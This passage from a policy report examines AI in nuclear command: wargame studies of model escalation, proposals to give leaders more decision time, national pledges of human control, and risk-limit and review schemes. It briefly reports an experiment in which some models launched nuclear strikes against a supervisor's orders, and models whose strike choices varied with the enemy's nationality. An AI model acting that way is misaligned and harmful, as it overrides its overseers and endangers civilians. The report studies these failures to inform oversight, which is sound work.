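Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models show how models behave and very little about how people would. This is a strong objection to using the results to predict a human crisis, but it matters less for judging a decision aid, because the buyer needs to know how the model behaves.

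Multiple-choice questions can also leave out reasonable responses. The benchmark didn't offer private messages to the enemy, consulting allies or asking for more information, which is often the best response to an uncertain warning. When Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all topics, only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed included anything nuclear, and most were close to one of the listed options. The limited options therefore don't seem to have distorted the results badly, though this was a small check.

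The language of the prompt can also affect what models recommend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models in both Japanese and English. Jensen and colleagues, whose own prompts were all in English, report that some of these models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same games or answer the same questions as the models, so it is unclear whether 23% is more than human advisers would recommend. A human baseline would help, but it would not establish the right answer. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) asked people to forecast nuclear escalation, they disagreed profoundly about how it works, including which paths were most likely and how far leaders could control them.

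The models in these studies are also out of date. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 experiment on twelve newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk. Evidence on models from the second half of 2026 is more informal. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 of their own civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The stronger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed it only weakly.

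Fitoussi ran his test partly for fun, and it involves a conventional strike, so it does not replicate the nuclear studies. But it suggests that the country named in a prompt can still change a newer model's advice, and that a result for one model may not hold for another of the same company and generation.

The percentages in all these studies are therefore nearly useless for predicting what a model would advise in a real crisis. The instability of the models' recommendations is much harder to dismiss, because the studies differ enough in design that no single flaw could explain all of it. In one study or another, recommendations changed with a deadline, a new objective, another country's name, a different language or a second run of the same prompt. The problem would probably persist with real intelligence reports, which are longer and more ambiguous than any of these prompts.

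Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer the same scenarios and evaluators to test whole systems with the instructions, documents and tools their users would have. For missile warning, such a test could mix scenarios of real attacks and false alarms, set a deadline like the one in Blair's timetable, and let the model recommend waiting for the radars. Officers could then take the same test with and without the model's advice, which would show whether the advice changes their decisions, and whether for better or worse.

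## Giving leaders more time to decide

In a 2018 law, Congress asked for a study of ways to give presidents more time for decisions about nuclear weapons. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, produced *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*. In it, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) found that better sensors would help little, because the flight time of the incoming missiles limits how long a president has to decide. Even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes. That might still matter in an attack on the leadership, since the president could use the extra time to leave Washington. Larger gains have to come from weakening the reasons to decide before the missiles land.

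### Riding out the attack

Under a ride-out policy, the president waits to see whether anything lands. This removes the deadline at minute 17 of Blair's timetable. If a warning of an ICBM attack is false, the president will know by about minute 30, because nothing will have exploded.

Davis wants planners to assume that the response to a surprise attack could wait many hours. He would keep launch on warning only as an option for times of extreme alert, and even then not as the default. But he opposes further cuts in American strategic weapons and supports modernising them.

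The direct loss from waiting would be up to about 400 ICBMs, which carry one warhead each. That is about 22% of the 1,800 promptly deliverable American warheads, a figure from the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Damage to the command system is the greater worry, but Davis reports that in the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s, the United States would still have retaliated massively after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps less coherently.

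Chambers and colleagues oppose giving up prompt launch. They want a president to be able to respond quickly to a limited nuclear strike, destroy enemy weapons before they are used, and launch American weapons before an attack destroys them. Only the last of these requires launching on warning. A country that had decided to ride out a large missile attack could still respond within hours to a nuclear strike on an ally, which means that much of their case is not an argument against riding out an attack.

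Podvig makes a better objection. A political decision not to launch on warning leaves the ability to do so in place, so leaders could immediately reverse the decision if the warning system reported a large attack. Davis adds that launching under attack was the default in practice during the Cold War, whatever policymakers intended. A policy of riding out an attack before retaliating would therefore have to change the procedures and exercises too.

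### Winnefeld's cancellable order

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and was later vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wants to give the president an option between launching at once and doing nothing. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) calls it "decide under attack". The president would order a response that submarines, bombers and any surviving ICBMs carry out a few hours later, unless a cancellation reaches them first.

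| | The attack is real | The warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Retaliation | Nuclear war by mistake |
| Wait without giving an order | Retaliation if the president or a successor survives to order it | No launch |
| Give a delayed order | Retaliation even if the president is dead | No launch if the cancellation gets through |

As with ride-out, most of the ICBMs would probably be lost under this option, but it removes the fear that killing the president would prevent retaliation. A president who was certain could still launch immediately. Winnefeld wants enemies to know about the option so they don't expect to escape retaliation by striking Washington.

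The only danger he sees is that, after a false warning led to a delayed order, the country could lose its entire command system, or lose the president with no successor at hand, before anyone could cancel the order. He considers the odds minuscule. That seems right for an ordinary malfunction in peacetime, but in a crisis one cyberattack might both create the false warning and cut the links needed to cancel the order.

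A submarine might also fail to receive the cancellation, and its commanders might not know. If eight submarines hold the order and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the cancellation, the chance that at least one fires is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%.

An order that can be cancelled is also easier to give. Suppose a president would launch at once on 1% of the false warnings that reached the White House. Given the option of a delayed order, the same president never launches at once but gives a delayed order on half of those warnings. If 0.8% of delayed orders still end in a mistaken launch, the risk is 0.5 × 0.8%, or 0.4% per false warning. That is less than half the original risk, but a much smaller improvement than the 0.8% figure suggests. These numbers are invented, and Winnefeld's proposal still looks good for a president who would otherwise feel forced to launch.

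### De-alerting and the race to restore readiness

De-alerting means making missiles physically slower to launch, for example by storing their warheads separately. Depending on the method, getting them ready again could take hours, days or months, so they could not be launched during a 30-minute warning, whatever the president believed. This is the main advantage of de-alerting over a ride-out policy, which depends on leaders holding back when they believe an attack is under way.

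A weaker measure has been in force since 1994, when the United States and Russia agreed to remove targeting information from their missiles. It adds almost no time, because the two minutes American crews need in Blair's timetable already include setting the targets.

Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, reviews the dispute over de-alerting. An international commission set up in Canberra recommended it in 1996, and Ford, a former American arms-control official, thinks Blair and Sagan made a thoughtful case for it. But many supporters also present it as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons, which makes officials doubt that it is compatible with deterrence while those weapons still exist. Ford does not accept the stand-downs of 1991 as a precedent. President George H. W. Bush took bombers and some missiles off alert that year, but he no longer needed most of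 those missiles, and the core of the force stayed ready.

The main objection to de-alerting is that it could make a crisis worse. Suppose two rivals each need 24 hours to put their warheads back on their missiles, and one begins six hours before the other. It would then have six hours in which only it could launch. Each government therefore wants to start first, and starting looks like preparation for an attack. Inspections would make this worse in one respect, because each side would see the other begin.

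Podvig takes this danger seriously but attributes it to the inspections. A missile that can't launch is safe from mistaken use whether or not a rival can check it. He proposes that each country keep its forces off alert most of the time without letting the other see when. Each would keep the right to return them to alert secretly and would practise doing so. An attacker could never tell when the missiles were off alert, so it would have to assume they were ready. The plan would not require a treaty or even an announcement. Podvig counts bombers and submarines on patrol as already de-alerted, so only the ICBMs would change much.

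This avoids a visible return to alert that could start a race, but it has problems of its own. If an enemy knew that missiles were off alert 90% of the time, an attack at a random moment would have a 90% chance of catching them unready, so the policy itself would have to stay secret, as well as the timing. In a crisis, leaders would probably restore their missiles to alert, so the protection would be missing when they were most likely to believe a false alarm. A rival would still have to assume that American missiles were ready, so it would have no new reason to relax its own launch procedures. Podvig accepts that his plan would build no confidence between the two countries. He also leaves the methods to people with access to secret details of the command systems.

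### Would 500 warheads be few enough?

Podvig concluded that keeping only about 500 warheads on alert on each side, and putting the rest in reserve, would not remove the incentive to launch on warning. Supporters of such proposals had argued that neither country could disarm the other in a first strike at that level, so neither would need to launch on warning. Podvig calculated the results of first strikes between the forces of 2005 and between forces of 500 alert warheads, and found that fewer Russian missiles survived in the 500-warhead case.

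How a country distributes its warheads matters as much as how many it has. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has 500 warheads, each with an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

| Defender's 500 warheads | Attack | Warheads that survive | Attacker's warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 silos, five warheads in each | Two warheads per silo | 100 × 0.2² × 5 = 20 | 300 |
| 500 silos, one warhead in each | One warhead per silo | 500 × 0.2 = 100 | 0 |

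Podvig assumed that Russia would keep several warheads on many of its silo missiles and would not move more of its force to sea, because its military had already rejected both changes. His finding therefore applies to the forces Russia was likely to keep and doesn't show that every force of 500 warheads would be vulnerable. It also rests on data from 2005.

### Retiring or moving the silo missiles

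Eliminating silo-based missiles would remove the minute-17 deadline for launching them before they are destroyed. Former defense secretary William Perry has called for phasing them out for this reason. Winnefeld would keep them, even though his option makes little use of them, because they are insurance against a technical failure in the submarines' missiles or warheads and only they allow an immediate response.

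Defenders of ICBMs also argue that the silos would force an enemy to use up many of its warheads. Aiming two at each of 400 silos would take 800, more than half of the 1,550 that the last arms treaty allowed Russia to deploy. Without the silos, a much smaller attack could hit every American nuclear base and command post on land. This is a reasonable argument for having the missiles but not for launching them early, because an attacker would use the same two warheads on each silo whether or not its missile was still inside.

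Mobile missiles are harder to target. Ford writes that analysts believed Soviet mobile missiles would "scatter on warning", leaving their garrisons for launch positions in the field before preparing to fire. Scattering can be reversed if the alarm is false, although a rival might mistake it for preparation to attack. In the late 1970s, the United States planned to shuttle a new type of missile among thousands of shelters in Nevada and Utah, but President Reagan dropped the plan in 1981.

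### Stronger links and better briefings

Ford disagrees with advocates of de-alerting, as do Chambers and colleagues, but they also want presidents to feel less rushed. Both recommend command links that would survive an attack, which would let a president delay the order to the submarines, though not the order to the ICBMs. The links cost money but don't weaken the ability to retaliate, which probably explains why so few people oppose them. Chambers and colleagues warn that engineers designed the system for a sudden, massive attack, and that a long war with repeated attacks on satellites and networks would test it in different ways.

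Ford also wants better missile defences, so that an attack would do less damage if the country rode it out. But they could increase China's existing fear of American defences and give it more reason to launch early.

Chambers and colleagues found that the people who would advise the president were poorly prepared. Operators rehearse constantly, but since the end of the Cold War senior officials have generally paid little attention to their part in the decision. They recommend annual exercises, with a former politician or a confidant of the president standing in for the president if necessary. They caution that an official who attends only one exercise may rely on it too heavily in a real crisis. They also suggest a handbook for each nuclear-armed adversary, covering what the president would need to know and which responses he or she would consider.

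The officers who run the emergency conferences have already made their scripts more conversational and less like an interrogation. A visual display could supplement the voice call. Both changes could help a president understand the briefing the first time, leaving more of the seven minutes to think. But a display has to be simple, and that simplicity can hide doubts about the data. Davis wants to make sure that decision aids do not favour a military response.

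The study seems too optimistic about intelligence on enemy preparations. An early alert would let officials assemble before any missile was launched, and Chambers and colleagues consider a mistaken alert fairly harmless because it would lead only to planning. But leaders who had spent the day planning for an attack would be quicker to believe a false warning of one.

### A second official's consent

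Requiring a second official to agree would leave the president less time to decide whether to launch on warning, because someone would have to find that official and repeat the briefing. If this took three minutes, the president's seven minutes would shrink to four. Chambers and colleagues want the procedures to keep supporting the president's sole authority, which defenders of that authority justify mainly by the need for speed.

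Requiring a second approval is much less likely to block a justified order if the response can wait. In the earlier example, the rule did more good than harm if mistaken orders were more than one-eighth as likely as justified ones. If several hours of searching raised the chance of reaching a willing official from 90% to 98%, that threshold would fall to (1 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.025, or one-fortieth. The official would also know by then whether anything had exploded, so the 20% chance of agreeing after a false warning should fall too.

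Davis's narrower rule, which covers only first use, would apply where the need for speed is usually weakest.

### Shared data, launch notices and hotlines

Governments can exchange live warning data during an alarm, or they can announce launches in advance. Podvig objects that conflicting data could cause the misunderstanding it was meant to prevent, but this applies only to live data. An advance notice arrives before any alarm and doesn't weaken a country's ability to retaliate. It helps only if it reaches the early-warning operators. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch didn't reach Russia's radar operators.

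In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urged both countries to keep exchanging launch notices as they had under New START, the treaty that limited their strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026. A separate 1988 agreement, which did not expire with New START, also requires at least 24 hours' notice before launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep observing the 1988 agreement, and neither side appears to have renounced it since.

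The gap in launch notification is bigger with China. On 6 July 2026, China fired a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific, and several countries in the region complained that its notice had come too late. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the United States and 40 other countries responded in August by calling for at least 24 hours' warning of such launches. The Hague Code of Conduct, a political agreement with 145 adherents, already commits its members to advance notice but sets no minimum time.

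The hotline between Washington and Moscow dates from 1963. In Blair's timetable, a call to Moscow would take part of the president's seven minutes, and the Russian leader would deny an attack whether or not there was one. A call would be more useful to a president who had decided to wait. The hotline could also help with a single stray missile, because the side that fired it would have a strong reason to explain at once.

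### American policy in late 2026

New START had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each on 700 missiles and bombers. On the day it expired, the two countries agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Tandon (2026) reported in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* that President Trump called for a new treaty, but his spokeswoman knew of no agreement to observe the old limits in the meantime.

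Little followed. In August a Russian official said there was no contact on strategic stability, and in late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by a Russian state outlet, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks at a November meeting in Shenzhen, but it mentions no specific measure.

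In *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (Department of War, 2026), Colby confirmed that the current review of guidance on nuclear use was not meant for the public and that there would be no new Nuclear Posture Review. NBC News reported that the review would add options for a regional war and give less weight to "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched.

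That shift could give Russian and Chinese leaders more time. The Arms Control Association argues that the requirement encourages them to launch early, because they expect an American strike to target their missiles. The shift would also weaken one of Chambers and colleagues' reasons for prompt American launches. But the association strongly opposes adding tactical weapons, which it expects would raise the risk of nuclear war. The published accounts of the review cover targets and weapons but not launch on warning. On 24 November two senators asked for a classified briefing, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*.

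Congress has taken steps that could have opposite effects on the pressure on a president to launch quickly. It has funded reopening missile tubes on submarines, which would put more weapons where they can survive an attack. It has also ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting extra warheads on Minuteman missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). The United States had reduced these missiles to one warhead each partly to make them less tempting targets. With more warheads in each silo, an attacker would gain more by hitting it, and a president would risk losing more by waiting to launch.

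Congress also requires the Air Force to keep at least 400 ICBMs deployed, and its annual defence acts have repeatedly barred spending on lowering their alert level. Retiring the missiles or de-alerting them openly would therefore need a change in the law, and the same ban would apply to Podvig's proposal to de-alert them secretly. A president could probably adopt Winnefeld's option by issuing new guidance to the military, but the Pentagon would have to report the change to Congress before it took effect.

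## Human control of launch: commitments, laws and reviews

Giving a president more time would require changes to war plans, forces or laws. Promising that a person will always control a nuclear launch is much easier, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some promise of this kind. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists none from Israel or North Korea.

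| Who made the commitment | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, joint paper, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Informing the decision and carrying it out |
| United States, report of May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | The same |
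| US Congress, section 1638, fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Britain, AI strategy, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | No particular stage |
| Russia, report of 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | No particular stage |
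| China, white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision |
| Pakistan, comments to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |

The Russian wording comes from an unofficial machine translation, so its finer points deserve little weight.

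### The decision and what leads up to it

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years earlier, in a paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France had also committed to human control over actions "informing" that decision. That word should cover warning software, intelligence summaries and draft options, where AI is most likely to influence a launch.

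In Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. Crews satisfy that principle by turning their keys, whatever information led to the order. The clause would rule out software that passed an order straight to the missiles.

The American promise may have weakened slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration replaced those words with "in all cases". Taken literally, the new wording would allow a long automated process with one person at the end, though it may just be a shorter way of promising the same thing.

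China's wording has become vaguer too. Saalman points out that its 2025 white paper went back to "relevant weapon systems", a phrase China had used at the UN in 2021, instead of naming nuclear weapons as Xi had done with Biden. The white paper also describes human control as a way to prevent "unauthorized actions", which doesn't cover a launch authorised by mistake.

India's foreign secretary promised in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. In October, Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the UN's disarmament committee that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions".

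Pakistan has accepted the broad wording about "informing and executing", which goes further than its own statement. Like the United States, Britain and France, it endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action, an international text on military AI that repeats that wording. China and India did not endorse the Blueprint.

No two of these governments have agreed on what "control", "involvement" or "critical" means. Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. The objection is fair, but Russia's own term, "decisive role", is no clearer. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop describes an operator who selects targets and authorises attacks on them, so it is of little help with warning systems. The Americans can't intend "informing" in its strictest sense, because rule-based software has long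 sorted satellite alerts before anyone sees them.

### One launch, judged by each promise

Suppose a model that combines satellite and radar data produces a false warning of an ICBM attack on the United States. The warning officer has no time to look at the separate feeds and passes the warning on. The president hears it at minute 9 of Blair's timetable and orders a launch at minute 16, and the crews turn their keys.

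The table shows how each wording applies to this case and to two variations, one in which the officer does more and one in which the officer does less. It treats all the promises as if they applied to the country that launched.

| Wording | Officer checks the separate feeds | Officer passes the assessment on unchecked | Software alerts the president directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the decision (Biden and Xi, India) | Met | Met | Met |
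| Human action in execution (section 1638) | Met | Met | Met |
| Political control (Britain, 2022) | Met | Met | Met |
| Control of weapons systems (China, 2025) | Met | Met | Met |
| "Meaningful" control or a "decisive" role (Pakistan, Russia) | Met | Arguable | Arguable |
| Informing and executing (joint paper, 2022) | Met | Arguable | Probably broken |

Only the last wording clearly distinguishes the three versions, and its entry in the middle column depends on whether passing on a result counts as "control and involvement". A government could argue that it does, because the officer was free to object, but it would be harder to argue that the officer controlled an assessment without having time to examine it.

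The left-hand column is more troubling. If the officer checks the feeds and is fooled too, the country starts a nuclear war by mistake without breaking any of its commitments. These commitments require a person to make the decision, but they set no standard for the evidence that person sees or the time available to weigh it.

The result could also depend on a tool that nobody had thought of as part of nuclear command and control. If a language model summarised the intelligence that led the president to expect an attack, officials would have to decide whether the summary was "critical to informing" the decision, a question they probably would not have asked before the crisis.

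### Votes and talks

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those that voted against. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) found that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. An earlier vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee was similar, at 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

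The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes beyond most of the national promises. It demands human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, including any AI in it, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and to share them voluntarily. An officer who never examined an AI model's assessment would have trouble meeting the demand for "oversight". General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't legally binding.

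Britain, France and the United States voted against a principle close to their own. Their vote is poor evidence that they want to automate launches, since states often reject a text because they object to the forum or to its other demands. In October 2026 the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The Assembly had put AI in nuclear command on its agenda for that autumn, but it seems not to have voted on a follow-up resolution.

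Other meetings produced little that would bind a nuclear-armed state. The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The American and Russian reports to it therefore remain statements by single governments. In December the parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control and specifically mentioned early-warning systems. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

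The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026. Just before the summit, Kimball (2026) had urged them in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* to start talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear systems. It isn't publicly clear whether the dialogue covers nuclear weapons. If it does, the word "informing" would be a good place to start, because China has never accepted it.

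### Telling leaders when AI was involved

Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options. This would take little effort and would not slow retaliation, but telling a president only that AI was involved would not help much. In the earlier two-sensor example, a president who wanted to be 95% sure during a crisis would launch on a double warning if the sensors failed independently, but wait if they shared a tenth of their false alarms. Officials would therefore help more by disclosing which sources went through the same model and how often those sources have been wrong together.

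Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check their practices. Auditors could, for example, trace whether two apparently separate assessments share a model, which nobody can do during an alarm. They would need access to some of a government's most secret systems, so they would probably be security-cleared experts from the same country, and foreign governments would have to accept their findings without verifying them.

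### Banning particular functions

A ban on AI issuing launch orders would add little to the existing promises. Banning it from recommending a launch would add more, but only if the ban also covered how software presents its findings. A screen that shows a 98% chance of attack contains no recommendation, but it might pressure a frightened president to launch as much as a recommendation would.

Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, argues that decision aids should be compared with the present system rather than judged by an absolute standard. A president facing an attack today has a short menu of prepared strikes and almost no way to change it. Software might let the president spare some targets, add others and see roughly how many civilians each version would kill. Ford thinks this could leave more room for moral judgement than there is now, even if hours with experienced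 advisers would be better still.

That is a good reason not to ban all decision aids. It is less convincing for a launch on warning, because a better choice of targets does not show whether the attack is real. Ford offers no test of such a tool. Banning recommendations and newly drafted options during an unconfirmed warning would give up little and still allow the software to help when there is time to check its output.

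Kimball also proposes talks on automated "firebreaks", technical blocks that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Like coded locks, these would serve negative control. Engineers would have to ensure that a faulty block could not stop a valid human order.

### A numerical limit on risk

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, prefer setting a standard for results to prescribing where in the process a human must be involved. They take the idea from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the American regulator set a goal that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once per million years of reactor operation. Operators have some freedom in how they meet such goals.

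Saltini and Pan suggest a general goal for nuclear command, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and a measurable limit, such as less than a 1 in 10 million chance of an accidental launch each year. They count launches based on false information as accidental, while this report calls them mistaken. Analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each safeguard that might catch it.

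Take an example with mostly invented numbers. Software reports a threat that doesn't exist once a year. Back-up systems miss 1 in 100 of these errors, and officers miss 1 in 12 of the rest, about the rate at which the West Point cadets followed wrong advice. The president launches on 1 in 100 of the warnings that get through. The yearly risk is

1 × 0.01 × 1/12 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000008, or 1 in 120,000.

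This is more than 80 times the proposed limit. If the back-up relies on the same model and repeats every error, the risk rises to 1 in 1,200.

Engineers can use such a tree to decide which safeguard to improve first. It is harder to prove that a real system meets the limit, because by the rule of three the record alone would have to cover 30 million years without a launch. The proof would therefore depend on the separate estimates and on whether the safeguards fail independently, and nobody can measure how often a president would act on a false warning. The existing system probably does not meet the limit, since even the bottom of Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's range (0.02% a year) is 2,000 times the limit.

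The Pentagon does set limits this strict for accidental detonation of a warhead, but there engineers can burn, crush and drop the parts.

The general goal looks more workable than the number. Analysts can judge whether AI makes things worse by comparing the same system with and without it. Some of the unknown quantities then cancel out, unless the AI changes how readily leaders believe a warning. Podvig expects better equipment to have that effect. Saltini and Pan accept that their method handles human and organisational failures poorly, but they think it would be worth trying even if it failed, because the failure would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

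There is no agreed technical standard for AI in nuclear command. Saltini and Pan found that international discussions had not defined what "safe" AI means in this setting, and in July 2026 the Arms Control Association still knew of no agreed limits or guidelines.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a study of how a country's nuclear systems could lead to a weapon being used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out periodic, independent reviews that cover AI. It warns that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need expertise in both fields.

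These reviews seem the most useful of the proposals, because reviewers can follow a false warning through the entire chain, including the intelligence tools outside nuclear command. The reviews don't require a rival's agreement or a definition of human control. But their findings depend on how much access the reviewers have, and they go out of date when someone retrains a model. A review every few years would also need a rule requiring a new check after major software changes.

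Congress ordered an American review in the defence act for fiscal 2022. No findings appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how far it examined AI or whether the Pentagon changed anything as a result. The order predates ChatGPT and the rush to use language models that followed. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but the government could still publish the review's scope, its date and the number of recommendations it has carried out.

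### What another country could verify

Saltini and Pan see no simple way to verify a promise of human control. Inspectors could most easily observe execution, for instance by watching crews turn keys during an exercise, although this would not rule out a hidden remote link. Commitments about "informing" are the most relevant to a mistaken launch but the hardest to verify, because inspectors would have to examine a rival's warning software and intelligence reports, which no government is likely to allow.

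A numerical limit would be no easier to verify, since each side would have to trust the other's secret estimates. Voluntary reports are a more realistic start. Participants at UN talks in Geneva in June 2026 discussed exchanges of information and voluntary pledges, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. A report naming the stages where a country uses AI would prove nothing by itself, but rivals could question its specific claims.

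### Do the pledges address the least likely danger?

Ford calls the Biden-Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" because he thinks leaders would be especially unwilling to hand the launch decision to a computer. Saltini and Pan believe that ruling out an AI that takes control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent an unintended launch, and that a human in the loop may offer only an "illusion of safety".

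Reports from conventional wars support their worry about human approval. Ford cites accounts of Israeli operators who treated the output of a targeting program called Lavender as if a person had made the decision. An operator using the American Project Maven could reportedly approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Ford says he can't judge these accounts from outside, and 45 seconds may be enough if the software has worked well. A person was in the loop throughout, but that alone shows little about how much judgement anyone exercised.

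The pledges still have some value. Perimeter and North Korea's law show that states do consider arrangements that work without their leaders, and some American analysts have called for an automated response. Ford sees some logic in letting AI direct strikes on an enemy's remaining weapons once all-out nuclear war has begun, though he concedes that this would hardly be consistent with what Biden and Xi agreed. A public promise makes such a system harder to propose and gives officials a reason to refuse to build it. That slightly reduces the risk of an unlikely but terrible outcome, and states give up almost nothing by making the promise.

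Ford is more worried about AI in conventional war between nuclear powers. Software that picks targets to win that war might choose a command post that also controls nuclear missiles, a danger Acton calls entanglement. None of the pledges about nuclear launch would restrict that choice.
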